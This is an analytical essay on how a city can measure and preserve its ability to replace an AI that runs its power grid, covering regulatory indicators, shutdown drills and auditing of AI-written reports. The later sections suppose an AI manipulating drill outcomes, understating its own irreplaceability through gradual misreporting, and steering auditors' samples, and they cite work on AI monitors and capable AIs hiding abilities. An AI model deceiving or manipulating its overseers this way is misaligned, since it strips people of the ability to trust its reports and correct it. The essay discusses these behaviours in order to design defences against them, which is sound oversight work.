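The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, proposes indicators that national authorities could use to track reliance on AI suppliers. They cover how critical a service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily firms could substitute another. The indicators have no legal force, and the report says that authorities are at an early stage of monitoring and lack good data. Surveys that collect this information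 can show that a whole industry is drifting towards one supplier, which no single bank would notice. But they usually ask firms how easily they could switch, and a firm that has never tried may not know.

European governments also want to rely less on American cloud companies. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor. Providers can still charge customers what the move costs them, but from 12 January 2027 they will have to do it for free, which lowers the exit cost. However, the Act mostly helps customers move data and applications. A city could move all its files and still have nobody who understood how the AI had set its relays.

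The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework goes further. Published in October 2025 for a €180 million purchase of cloud services for EU institutions, it scores bidders on eight objectives, including whether people in Europe could run and maintain the technology without help from a foreign supplier, and whether they have the documentation and source code to do so. This is close to measuring what share of repairs others can make. But the framework applies to bidders for that contract and addresses foreign control, so a European supplier could score well even if no other European company could repair its systems.

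None of these tools can show whether a supplier creates dependence deliberately, though rules on documentation and audits could make the attempt less profitable.

### Shutdown drills

A city can learn most about its fallback by turning the AI off for a while. Ordinary outages provide some of the same information without a planned shutdown, and Wu's figures suggest they happen often. But they come at random times, and most are too short to show whether a crew could work without the AI for a week.

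Other industries deliberately test their ability to handle failures. Reliability rules in North America require grid operators to test, at least once every three years, the generators they would use to restart the network after a total blackout. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shuts down the company's servers during working hours, so that its engineers have to build services that keep running when a server fails.

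A drill may cost little compared with what it protects. In the earlier bargaining example, the AI was worth $100 million a year to the city, which could get only $20 million without it after losing most of its skills. The difference is about $220,000 a day, so four days of drills a year would cost nearly $900,000. If overtime and planning bring the total to $2 million, the drills pay for themselves as long as they keep the city's fallback at least $4 million a year higher than it would otherwise be, because the supplier takes half of the gap between the AI's value and the fallback. A fallback of $80 million that shrinks by 3% a year falls by more than $4 million within two years.

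This calculation treats every day without the AI as equally bad, but a real drill could go wrong and black out the city. If the drills carry a 1% chance each year of causing a blackout that costs $500 million, that adds $5 million to their expected annual cost, and they have to keep the fallback $14 million higher to be worth running. A drill could also kill someone. A city that has waited too long may find that a proper drill is too dangerous to run, which indicates how much it depends on the AI.

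The city can reduce the danger by switching one district at a time to manual control, on a mild day, with the AI ready to take over again. But small drills can make the city seem more prepared than it is. Suppose it has ten districts and twelve engineers, and running one district by hand takes all twelve. Each district could pass its drill in turn, but if the AI stopped everywhere at once, the city would need 120 engineers.

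If the AI adjusts batteries and chargers too fast for any crew to take over, the realistic drill is to hand the work to a rival's AI, or to switch those devices to a simpler fixed schedule and measure how much power the city can still deliver.

Drills also need to be hard to predict. Engineers who know the date can study for it, and an AI that knows the date can change the result. It could leave the grid unusually stable the evening before, so the crew copes easily and the council decides it has nothing to worry about. Or it could leave the grid fragile, so the drill fails and the council never dares to run another. Drawing the date by lot and keeping it out of any system the AI can read would make it harder to prepare for the drill or manipulate it, though an unannounced drill is also more dangerous.

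### When the AI writes the reports

A busy council would naturally ask an AI to collect these measurements, probably the one that already runs the grid, because it has the data. That AI would then be reporting on how easily it could be replaced.

AI developers face a version of this problem now. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that the main oversight of the AI agents developers use internally now comes from other AI systems, often built from the developer's own models. It calls for independent evaluators to work inside the companies and test whether those monitors would detect misbehaviour and should be trusted. Mohseni similarly recommends taking monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch.

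An AI could hide a large decline in the fallback by adding a small misstatement each year. If the true fallback starts at 80 and falls by 3% a year, and each report overstates the latest result by just enough to cancel the fall, the reports will show 80 every year. An auditor who checks only whether this year's change is plausible would have to detect a discrepancy of about 3%, which is smaller than the measurement error. After ten years the true figure is 59, and an auditor who ignored the reports and measured the fallback from scratch would easily detect the 21-point difference.

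An otherwise honest supplier might also skew its figures to make its AI look easier to replace. If the council would replace any AI that looked too hard to replace, every AI that benefits from staying has a reason to look replaceable, in the same way that capable AIs in Mohseni's model have a reason to hide their abilities. A rule that triggers a closer investigation creates less of this incentive than one that automatically cancels the contract.

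Checking a random sample of the underlying records would also help. Suppose the AI files 200 repair records a year and falsely marks 20 of them as repairs that anyone could have made. If an outside engineer picks 10 records at random and tries to repeat the repairs, she has about a 66% chance of testing at least one false record. With 30 records, the chance is about 97%. She has to choose the records herself and get the components from the warehouse, because an AI that picked the sample or supplied a simulation of the relays could steer her towards the repairs that work.
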